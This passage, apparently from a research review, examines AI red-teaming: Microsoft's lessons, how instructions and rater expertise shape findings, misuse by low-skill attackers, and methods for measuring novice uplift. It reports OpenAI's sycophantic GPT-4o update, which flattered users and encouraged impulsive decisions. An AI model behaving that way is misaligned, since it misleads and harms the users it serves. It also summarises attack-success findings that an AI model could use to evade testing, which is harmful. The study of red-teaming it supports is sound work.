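*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of much more experienced testers, Microsoft's red team, which had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations by October 2024. One of the team's main lessons is that basic methods often work as well as technically advanced ones, and sometimes better. The advanced methods use a model's internal calculations to construct an attack. They need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow. The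 team recommends concentrating on simple methods because real attackers are more likely to use them.

These testers do seem to notice simple methods, but finding a simple method may still take knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled an automated detector of fraudulent sites. The people who made the pages used simple tricks but drew on knowledge of the field to choose them. Once someone explains a trick online, however, a novice can copy it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report that handmade methods spread on forums much more widely than machine-generated ones.

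Microsoft's testers also imitate people who mean no harm. When they plan an operation, they specify whom to imitate, such as a scammer or a typical chatbot user. In recent operations, they have held long conversations with chatbots while posing as people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended to hurt themselves. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender, sent each request 50 times and counted how often the images showed men and women.

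Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when a user has worked to extract it. They add that most AI safety research assumes the user has bad intentions and so overlooks these accidents.

Experienced testers can evidently think of vulnerable users when their employer makes it part of the job, but it is unclear how well they imitate those users. Microsoft's paper doesn't compare the testers' messages with those of people in real distress, and in the Oxford medical trial, a language model told to act as a patient was a poor substitute for a real one. Human testers may do better, particularly if someone who knows such users helps them. Microsoft is writing guidelines for these tests, including scenarios for the testers to use, with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, so in this case domain experts are drawing attention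 to vulnerable users.

The paper is also Microsoft's account of its own work. It describes the routes that the company's testers thought of, so it can't show how many others customers later found.

### How much of the gap comes from the instructions

Weidinger and colleagues found few requests for everyday advice in three exercises: their own, an early one by Anthropic, and a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention. They sorted the conversations from these exercises, along with real ones that users had flagged, into 20 topics. The counts for some other topics help explain such gaps.

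| Share of conversations about | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and software | 13.5% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Medicine and wellbeing | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The gap for images and software may simply reflect the test setup. Weidinger and colleagues didn't let their testers upload documents, so the testers couldn't have found cases where a model misreads a file.

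Medical topics show that instructions can change what testers raise. Testers in the two open-ended exercises raised these topics about as often as users flagged them. Weidinger and colleagues told their testers to try to break a set of rules that included medical ones, and the share of medical topics was nearly four times as high. Equal shares don't guarantee equal coverage, since 139 medical conversations could all concern the same worry about the same drug.

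The flagged conversations are an incomplete guide to what testers should look for. A would-be criminal who gets useful help won't report it, which is probably one reason malicious requests are so rare in the flagged conversations. A vulnerable user who believes a harmful answer won't report it either. The comparison is therefore most useful for faults that users notice and resent, and readers can learn very little from it about malicious novices.

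Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tried to measure how much the instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions were a single line, while others ran to hundreds of words of rules, definitions and examples. Two exercises that tested the same system for the same harm could give testers almost entirely different instructions.

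Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set in nine ways, targeting physical harm, psychological harm or harm to a person's autonomy at one of three levels of detail, from the general kind of harm down to one particular example. An AI attacker produced 100 attempts from each of the 45 versions, and the researchers aimed them at five models, for 22,500 attempts in total. After discarding failed responses, they had 20,812 results, and another AI model judged which attempts had succeeded.

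| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Named only the general kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Named a narrower category | 16.1% |
| Named one particular harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Gave examples | 21.7% |
| Gave no examples | 14.4% |
| Defined the harm | 15.1% |
| Didn't define the harm | 18.7% |

The biggest difference, associated with including examples, is also one of the least certain. Whether a version contained examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five original texts it came from. Other differences between those texts, such as their tone or the role they give the tester, could therefore explain the result. The researchers controlled the kind of harm and the level of detail directly, so those results are more trustworthy.

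The effect of more specific instructions depended on the type of harm. For psychological harm, the kind that matters most for users in distress, the attacker succeeded 20.7% of the time with general instructions, 16.0% with a narrower category and 22.7% with one particular harm. For physical harm, success fell steadily from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific. A heavily guarded model tended to refuse when the instructions named an especially dangerous example.

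Feffer and colleagues also compared the effect of the instructions with the effect of the choice of model to test. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by about 1.31. If an attacker succeeds 17% of the time, changing the kind of harm would raise that to about 20%, and changing the model would raise it to about 21%. Readers who see that testers found little psychological harm should therefore check the instructions before attributing that result to the model.

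This experiment can't establish how much of the supposed blind spot is due to instructions. The attackers were all AI models, so there were no human experts or novices whose ideas could be compared. The experiment also measured how often attempts worked, whereas coverage errors concern attempts that nobody makes. Instructions with examples could raise the success rate by encouraging an attacker to repeat one reliable trick, which would make coverage worse. People may also respond to instructions differently from models, since they can get bored with them, misread them or ask the organiser what they mean. Feffer and colleagues present the simulations as a reason to study human red-teamers, not as a replacement for doing so.

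Still, the instructions are the simplest explanation for many of the gaps in practice. A tester given a quarter of a keyword list could miss a harm to teenagers without having a blind spot. Instructions less obviously explain why people in open-ended exercises also ignored everyday requests, but their task was still to attack the system. Someone told to make a chatbot misbehave has much more reason to ask it about crime than to ask which pension to choose.

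### Whether laypeople find what experts miss

No published study appears to have given domain experts and novices the same model, instructions and number of hours, then compared the failures each group found. Without one, nobody can calculate what share of failures experts find or say whether they all miss the same ones. A company that can afford ten more testers therefore doesn't know whether to hire toxicologists or people with no chemistry training.

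Even the nearest comparisons fit this question poorly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes the Anthropic exercise that Weidinger and colleagues used, in which crowd workers attacked the company's early models. None of the workers asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned partly from code, and the researchers thought that more domain experts might have done so. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found kinds of successful attack that the crowd workers had missed, including one that needed only a brief, simple request. But the comparison did not control for how long each group spent, and the staff's expertise was in AI, not in a field such as medicine or chemistry.

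How experts are selected can affect what they look for. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that many of the outside experts it recruited to test the model had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and what they probed. In automated testing, expert guidance can make attacks more effective without widening their range. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that such guidance mostly amplified weaknesses that random search had already found.

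Laypeople with personal experience of a harm can find failures quickly. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups each spent about 45 minutes trying to make a model produce harmful replies. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded (an average of 2.6 per person), 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. Participants found the work demanding and emotionally draining. The study had no comparison group of professionals, so it doesn't show whether professionals would have found the same failures.

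For each demographic group that testers had to target, Weidinger and colleagues planned for half the attacks to come from members of that group and half from other people, so that the two could be compared. Both sets of attacks succeeded about equally often. Personal experience may still have led people to find different failures, which a success rate would not show.

Comparing experts and novices by success rate ignores how many different faults each group finds. Suppose experts succeed in 60 of 100 attempts and novices in 20 (these figures are invented). If all 60 expert successes exploit the same five faults, while the novices' 20 expose 15 different ones, the company learns more from the novices, even though the experts' success rate is three times as high.

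Public exercises bring in a wider range of people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes three of the largest. NIST, the US standards institute, ran a pilot exercise with an online qualifying round open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. Another took place alongside CAMLIS, a 2024 conference on machine learning and security. Singapore ran the third, to look for bias in nine countries and languages.

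Even when anyone can enter a red-teaming contest, the organisers still decide what the testers do. In the NIST exercise, participants followed set scenarios and tried to get as many rule-breaking replies as possible from three models. A worried parent who enters such a contest no longer uses the models as a worried parent would. Participants at DEF CON also behaved differently from everyday users, and everyday advice made up only 0.4% of the conversations. People who volunteer for a contest are also likely to know more about AI than people who never hear of the contest.

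Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They object that the public can test systems only after companies have built them and has no say during development. They also want evaluators to start from people's everyday experiences of harm. That would do more to reveal novices' routes to harm than another contest, because participants wouldn't have to pretend to be attackers.

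A red-teamer at a Chinese company told Ren and colleagues that his firm looked for "high-quality users", trained them and placed them among its professional testers to cause disruption. But users who were selected for aggression and then trained may have little in common with the firm's ordinary customers.

### Misuse by people with little skill

Developers' misuse reports show some of how people use a model after testing ends. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic on North Korean workers who fraudulently take remote jobs at technology companies. North Korea used to spend years training these workers. According to Anthropic, people who couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English were now passing technical interviews with Claude's help and keeping the jobs.

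A red-teamer could easily miss this route because most of the replies might be harmless. Someone checking them one at a time would see working code and polite emails. The harm comes from who is asking and why. To anticipate that harm, a tester would have to consider what an unskilled person could do by relying on the model all day, as well as which forbidden questions it might answer.

A programmer might assume that people who can't program can't hold down a programming job, much as teachers in the algebra studies assumed that pupils who couldn't handle equations couldn't solve story problems. The North Korean workers got round the standard requirement much as the pupils did. But Anthropic's account doesn't show that its red-teamers made this assumption, or what they had tried.

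In a larger study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts scoring at least medium rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. More people with low or moderate skill were using the model during live attacks, not just to prepare for them.

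Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28, which means it accounts for about 8% of the variation. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar* reports that the least skilled people in the data used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

Guru and colleagues point out that cybersecurity analysts have judged attackers by signs such as technical skill and the number of techniques they use, and that neither is now a good guide to how much AI helps a person. Red-teamers who judge attackers the same way might spend too much of their time imitating highly skilled ones. The mistake would be understandable, since these signs served analysts well until recently.

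The correlation may understate how much skill matters, though, because Guru and colleagues could study only people whom Anthropic had caught and on whom it had enough detail. The most careful attackers may have escaped notice, and the least skilled may have done too little to describe. Leaving out both extremes would tend to weaken the correlation. Better detection may explain part of the rise in high scores. The score reflects how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded, so it can't show that unskilled people do as much damage as skilled ones.

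Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It describes a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys and various criminals seeking money, each of whom kept up campaigns against several victims. Anthropic believes such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, not because they were typical. One concerns a suspected Russian espionage group, which is clearly skilled. Another concerns a loose network of criminals, whom Anthropic introduces as examples of "advanced threat actors", yet one member left his own server's address and several access codes exposed. Capable attackers can be careless about hiding, so it is often hard to tell whether a case counts as low-skill misuse.

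Reports like these show that people with limited skill misuse models, and most novices in the computer-based biology study gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. But the reports don't show that testers failed to foresee the misuse. A company may know about a route before release and leave it open because closing it would block too many legitimate users. For example, a model that refused to help anyone with code for a new job would turn away too many people with honest reasons for asking. Developers could settle many of these cases by checking their records to see whether a red-teamer had tried the route before release and, if not, whether the instructions had allowed for it.

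## Who judges whether an output is harmful or wrong

After a tester gets a reply from a model, someone has to decide whether it counts as a failure. Specialists asked to decide may judge the reply by what would happen if they used it themselves. This grading error can make the reply seem less harmful, or less useful, than it would be to a novice.

### One set of instructions, two readers

Suppose a chatbot's instructions for making cotton curtains are to measure the window, cut the fabric, sew it and then wash it. A dressmaker hardly notices the mistake, because she always washes cotton before she cuts it. A beginner follows the steps in order, the cotton shrinks by 5%, and his two-metre curtains end up ten centimetres too short.

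The instructions also recommend too thick a needle and leave out the lining. The dressmaker gives them 3 out of 10 because nobody could make decent curtains by following them. But the beginner learned from them that curtains need heading tape, the strip along the top that holds the hooks, and he made curtains that hang, though they are short and puckered. If the company had wanted to stop people making curtains, the dressmaker's low mark would have been falsely reassuring.

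A grader of medical advice who assumes anyone would notice a problem will miss harm to ordinary users. In tests for weapons misuse, a grader who dismisses an output because it "would never work" may miss that it helps a malicious novice, who might need only the name of a method to start searching. Most of the evidence is about medical advice.

### Whether laypeople notice bad advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) write in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* that doctors who see many inaccurate answers are likely to dismiss a model as useless, even though a layperson may find the same answers persuasive and act on them. They took 150 questions from a website where doctors reply to the public, had GPT-3 answer them too, and asked four doctors to judge the AI's answers. They then showed samples of the answers to laypeople without naming the source.

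In the main comparison, 96 laypeople judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the human doctors' answers. They were about as willing to follow the AI answers as the doctors' answers.

The result is weaker than it sounds because an answer could be labelled "low accuracy" without being wrong. It got that label if three doctors chose "maybe" and the fourth chose "yes". Some of the labels may also reflect distrust of AI. When three of these doctors also rated human answers, knowing which answers came from the AI, they rated the AI's lower. Six other doctors who didn't know the source saw no significant difference.

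Other research suggests that experts can be too dismissive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises studies in which novices tended to follow even poor advice from AI, while experts tended to discount even good advice. Experienced radiologists who dismissed AI advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

Laypeople notice many mistakes. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers, five of them inaccurate, about common complaints. The share who thought an inaccurate answer was accurate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for a headache with disturbed vision, and was 27% for chest pain. People may be better at judging advice about familiar, minor complaints than advice about complaints where a mistake could be fatal.

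These figures probably overstate how well the public can spot inaccurate answers. Everyone saw the answers in the same order, and each inaccurate answer came straight after an accurate one about the same complaint. Someone with chest pain at home has no such comparison. The researchers also decided themselves which answers were accurate, without asking a clinician.

People sometimes act on bad answers. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who was hospitalised with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on how to eat less salt. A chemist grading that advice would probably have seen that it was dangerous, but might not have expected anyone to follow it.

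### What five doctors and ten laypeople saw in the same answers

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* tested three models on 30 questions posted on a medical forum. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The two groups rated different qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
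| Doctors: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Doctors: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: gives clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Laypeople rated the models similarly only on trust, although the paper describes their ratings as showing little difference in general. They ranked the models for clear steps in the same order as the doctors ranked them for accuracy, with a wider gap, but reversed that order for ease of understanding. The choice of question therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of rater. A company relying on lay ratings would have picked the model the doctors thought most accurate if it asked about clear steps, and the one they thought least accurate if it asked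 about ease of understanding.

The researchers also compared ratings of individual answers from the same model. ChatGPT answers that doctors considered more accurate and more complete were harder for laypeople to understand, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.38. A likely reason is that a more complete answer contains more to understand. Laypeople put more trust in Gemini answers that doctors considered more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47. For the other two models, laypeople's trust was almost unrelated to doctors' accuracy ratings.

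With only 30 answers per model, these correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.37 runs from about −0.64 to −0.01, and neither of the other models showed the same pattern. The researchers calculated 45 correlations and found eight statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance. The two negative correlations were among the weaker of the eight.

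The ratings were also noisy. Reliability, which would be 1 if a second panel were certain to give the same scores, was 0.49 for the doctors' averages and 0.50 for the laypeople's. By the standard formula, that implies about 0.16 for a single doctor and 0.09 for a single layperson. The laypeople were about 25 years old on average and all had a degree or were studying for one, so they were not typical patients. Nobody asked them whether an answer was correct or what they would do after reading it, so the study can't show how often they would have been misled by a mistake that a doctor would catch.

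### When the experts disagree

Calling a novice's grade an error assumes an expert view to compare it with, and in mental health there may be several. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written answers using the same instructions. Their agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

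Some of the three evaluators were regularly harsher than others because each consistently applied their own coherent approach to treatment, not because they were careless. The paper concludes that a larger panel wouldn't resolve this. A larger panel could at least show how common each approach is, which a panel of three can't.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians grading mental-health answers agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. These percentages include agreement expected by chance, which can be high when most answers are safe, because two people who call nearly everything safe will usually agree. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, pairs of annotators agreed on 73% of answers, but their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.31.

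The *DisaBench* annotators ranked the categories of harmful request in almost the same order but disagreed about how severe each one was. They were most concerned about harms related to their own disabilities. People with experience of a harm may therefore be good at showing a company which problems matter most, even if they can't agree on whether a particular reply is harmful.

One way to reduce disagreement is to have experts write the criteria and other people apply them. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Raters who weren't specialists then reached substantial agreement. This shows the criteria were clear, but the researchers have not yet checked whether specialists would give the same verdicts.

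### How the definition of harm changes the result

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a harmful reply. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the matter to whatever program did the scoring.

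To see how much this matters, the researchers ran the same attack on two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 520 harmful requests each. They scored the 1,040 replies with eight automatic evaluators taken from the papers, and one researcher also labelled every reply by hand.

| Share of attacks counted as successful | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
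| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 looked like the safer model in the HarmBench results but the less safe one in the moderation tool's results. The HarmBench classifier missed many replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. The moderation tool flagged refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs.

All eight evaluators agreed on 89% of the replies, but nearly all of those were failed attacks. The 112 replies they disagreed about included 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled harmful. High overall agreement can therefore hide disagreement about most of the harmful replies. All eight evaluators still rated a second, much stronger attack far above the first.

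Part of the disagreement comes from conflating whether the model did what the user asked with whether its reply could cause harm. When asked for fake news, one model complied, but its story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear was too absurd for anyone to believe. For requests about weapons or hacking, Wan and colleagues counted any reply that gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work. That rule avoids the mistake of dismissing flawed instructions, but it also counts some that would help nobody.

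Grading harm also takes knowledge of the subject. The human annotator could judge whether code would run, but a person who knows little about a country may accept an invented claim about its history. Because this researcher was the only annotator, their verdicts are one point of comparison, not the correct answers. None of the nine sets of verdicts shows what a novice would have done with the replies.

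### How wording changes laypeople's verdicts

Replacing specialists with members of the public brings other errors. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a collection of harm judgements, people in the United States rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores each person had given to differently worded requests with the same meaning.

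The same person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request.

Wording may not explain all of this. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, so scores can change even when the wording doesn't. The *PluriHarms* raters never saw the same request twice, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in their scores came from the wording. *PluriHarms* also treats only three pairs of requests as equivalent, and some of these are debatable. One request about taking an app apart includes an assurance that nobody will exploit it, but its supposed equivalent doesn't.

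When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. Consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Part of this difference may be automatic, since someone who gives almost everything 95 will look consistent. Age, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't avoid inconsistent raters by screening recruits for those traits.

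The study doesn't compare laypeople with experts, who might be just as sensitive to wording. It also concerns requests, and people may judge replies differently.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's testers noticed the problem in April 2025, after tests with ordinary users had missed it.

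OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good. But some of the staff who talk to each new model before release had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, finishing on April 25, and began to withdraw it three days later. It calls the release "the wrong call" and says it should have paid more attention to these testers.

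OpenAI says that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style, but the testers may have been more specific than that. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that three employees said the team responsible for the model's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Users in the trial preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day, and OpenAI gave those results more weight than the concerns.

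This counts against the idea that experts overlook harm to ordinary people. But the testers were experienced designers of model behaviour, not doctors or chemists, and their job, like that of usability specialists, is to consider how a product affects its users. The case is therefore weak evidence about the blind spots of domain experts, but much stronger evidence that asking users what they like can't replace expert judgement.

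User approval had also helped cause the problem, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why such ratings can mislead. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those with the sycophantic model became about 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. Yet across the three experiments, people rated sycophantic replies as better and trusted those models more.

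Nobody asked the users in OpenAI's trial whether the model was harming them, and many couldn't have known. Other users complained as soon as the update reached everyone, so OpenAI's view of what users thought also depended on which users it heard from.

OpenAI's instructions to its testers also had gaps. It had no sycophancy test that a model had to pass before release, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI says it hadn't focused on how many people were turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Yet Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She had tested an earlier model's replies about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts years before.

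### Which judgements need experts, novices or both

Experts should judge whether a reply is correct, what it leaves out and how bad the consequences of a mistake would be. Laypeople's trust in an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy. Where experts disagree as much as the psychiatrists did, evaluators should report the disagreement instead of just averaging the ratings.

Only novices can show whether they understand a reply, notice its mistakes and act on it. Evaluators will learn more by watching what novices do, as the Oxford researchers did, than by asking them for ratings, because people can rate a reply highly and still be worse off for reading it.

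Estimating how much harm a reply would do takes both expert judgment and evidence about how novices respond. If the rates that Denecke and Gabarron found held in general, a wrong answer about a headache with disturbed vision would convince 36 in 100 readers, and one about heartburn would convince 11. A doctor can tell that both answers are wrong and that the headache might be an emergency, but would have to guess how many readers each answer would convince. Similarly, a specialist can identify the step missing from flawed instructions for something dangerous, but can't tell how many novices would work it out for themselves.

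## Ways to find out what novices will do

The table lists methods evaluators can use to check their assumptions about beginners, which of the four errors each method can correct, and what each requires.

| Method | Errors it can correct | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Level, and order if researchers score each task separately | $1.9 million and more than a year for the eight-week laboratory trial |
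| Close observation of a few novices | Coverage and grading | About ten people, and weeks to months of work |
| Laypeople as red-teamers | Coverage | Recruitment, pay and support for testers |
| Records of real use | Coverage and some grading | Access to private conversations, usually after release |
| Simulated novices | Some coverage | Little money, but real people to check them against |
| Forecasts before a trial | Level and order | A survey, and a trial to check it against |

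### Randomised trials

Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR that it cost $1.9 million. He estimates that two biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million (the Virology Capabilities Test) and $2.9 million (LAB-Bench). Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, which makes it look like much better value than a trial. But Righetti points out that benchmarks have been useful mainly for showing that models are worse than experts, and models now beat the experts on most of them within months.

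The 153 participants could each spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, nearly 24,000 hours in all, so the trial cost about $80 for each hour of a novice's time. Four people spent more than a year designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval, recruiting participants and running the study. Righetti thinks an experienced team could work faster, but says that people who can organise such a trial are harder to find than funding.

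AI companies launched four frontier models while the trial ran. A company usually releases a model a few days to a few weeks after finishing it, so it can't wait for a trial this long. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and testing every new model on benchmarks in between. The trials would show whether benchmark scores still predict what novices can do. This could work for a model that a company hosts, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

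A trial is the best way to correct an error of level, but only if enough people succeed. In Active Site's trial, one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups' rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's success rate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold for new causal claims (p < 0.005 instead of p < 0.05), which would raise the number to about 540 in each group, seven times as many people as took part in Active Site's trial.

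Trials can use fewer people if each person does many tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five people tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, with or without an AI agent, and the benefit of using the agent was statistically significant. But all five were co-authors of the study and knew when they were using AI, so their expectations could have influenced the result. Repetition is also a problem in studies of novices, because participants gain experience each time they do a task.

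A trial can understate what determined people would achieve, because many participants may be slow to learn how to use the model well. In Active Site's trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model identify what went wrong. Righetti says more data is needed to know whether such photographs do help. Someone with a strong motive could also practise for a year instead of eight weeks, or use tools that other people build on the model after its release. But a trial like this could also overstate the danger, because Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, models without the usual filters and no need to hide what they were doing.

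### Watching a few people closely

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller study by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a protein. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Three people with ChatGPT and one without it completed the three-day procedure on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with ChatGPT and three without it, but a chemical test found the protein in samples from only three and two of them, respectively.

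A difference of one person is far too small to measure uplift, and staff had also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers conclude that studies like theirs shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the mistakes people make at each step, to find out how a model helps or hinders them.

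Their early sessions show why this is useful, since they revealed problems that a developer could act on and a success rate would not show. Volunteers first used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, which often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Most found the video and voice distracting and went back to reading text. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the red-button problem, but users said its long replies slowed them down.

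The researchers also recommend dividing a procedure into parts, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next. In Active Site's trial, participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so the trial provides less evidence about the later task.

A study of ten people will miss many of the methods that work only rarely. As a rule of thumb, the Los Alamos researchers suggest that if an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, a study should include at least 100 people using AI. Such an attacker would average about 100 attempts, so even a method that works one time in 100 would matter. But a study of 100 people has only a 63% chance of including anyone for whom such a method works, and raising that to 95% would take about 300 people.

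Aiming for statistical significance still makes sense when the question is how well novices do. Active Site needed its 76 internet-only participants to show how much virologists had overestimated beginners. A large trial can also keep the detailed records that a small study relies on. Rodriguez and colleagues used that trial's chats and notebooks to find out where novices had gone wrong, but their analysis appeared more than a year after the trial. Righetti's list of problems for future teams to solve includes searching hundreds of pages for a model's bad advice.

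### Members of the public as testers

Laypeople who red-team a system use their own words, so they can correct errors of coverage. But they need to resemble the people the company is worried about, who may be hard to recruit. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in four countries to complete tasks with an AI customer-service agent, such as returning an online order, in a session of about 40 minutes. They wanted about 40 people from each group but could recruit only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over.

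The agent did worst with those 22 people. It completed 33% of their tasks, compared with 52% for speakers of Standard American English in the same age group. A company that tested its product on whoever signed up first could easily have missed this gap.

Testers also need protection. The Los Alamos researchers say that laboratory materials must be harmless even if a beginner combines them wrongly, and that staff should watch participants at all times. People who try to get an AI system to produce abuse or advice on self-harm may find the work distressing. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues organised a workshop on expanding red-teaming while protecting testers' well-being (*Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, 2026). Their suggestions include libraries of scenarios and roles for testers to play. Playing a role might spare testers from drawing on their own painful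 experiences, but it also replaces some of their ideas with the organiser's.

Paid volunteers differ from the people they stand in for. A company can't recruit would-be poisoners, and it would be wrong to ask someone in a mental-health crisis to test a chatbot. Volunteers lose nothing if they follow bad advice, and they can quit when they get bored. The Los Alamos researchers suggest that paying participants could imitate an attacker's motivation, but warn that it may attract people who care mainly about the money. They expect most studies to use college students, who are likely to be motivated and to know something about AI.

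Lay testers can show that a failure is easy to reach by finding it, but if they don't find it, that is much weaker evidence that it is hard to reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that a risk isn't necessarily low just because a red team didn't find it, especially if the team had limited access or resources.

### Records of real use

Real conversations are the best evidence of what people type, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to use them on a large scale. But these records are private, so outside researchers can rarely check a developer's conclusions. The records also come from models already in use, so they may miss things people will only try with a more capable model. Customers or victims would then be the first to encounter any new failures.

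Records can also show how much testers missed before release. Software companies measure this with an escape rate, which *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) defines as the share of security flaws first discovered when the software is already in use. If testers found 60 of a chatbot's known failures and the other 40 were discovered after release, the escape rate would be 40%.

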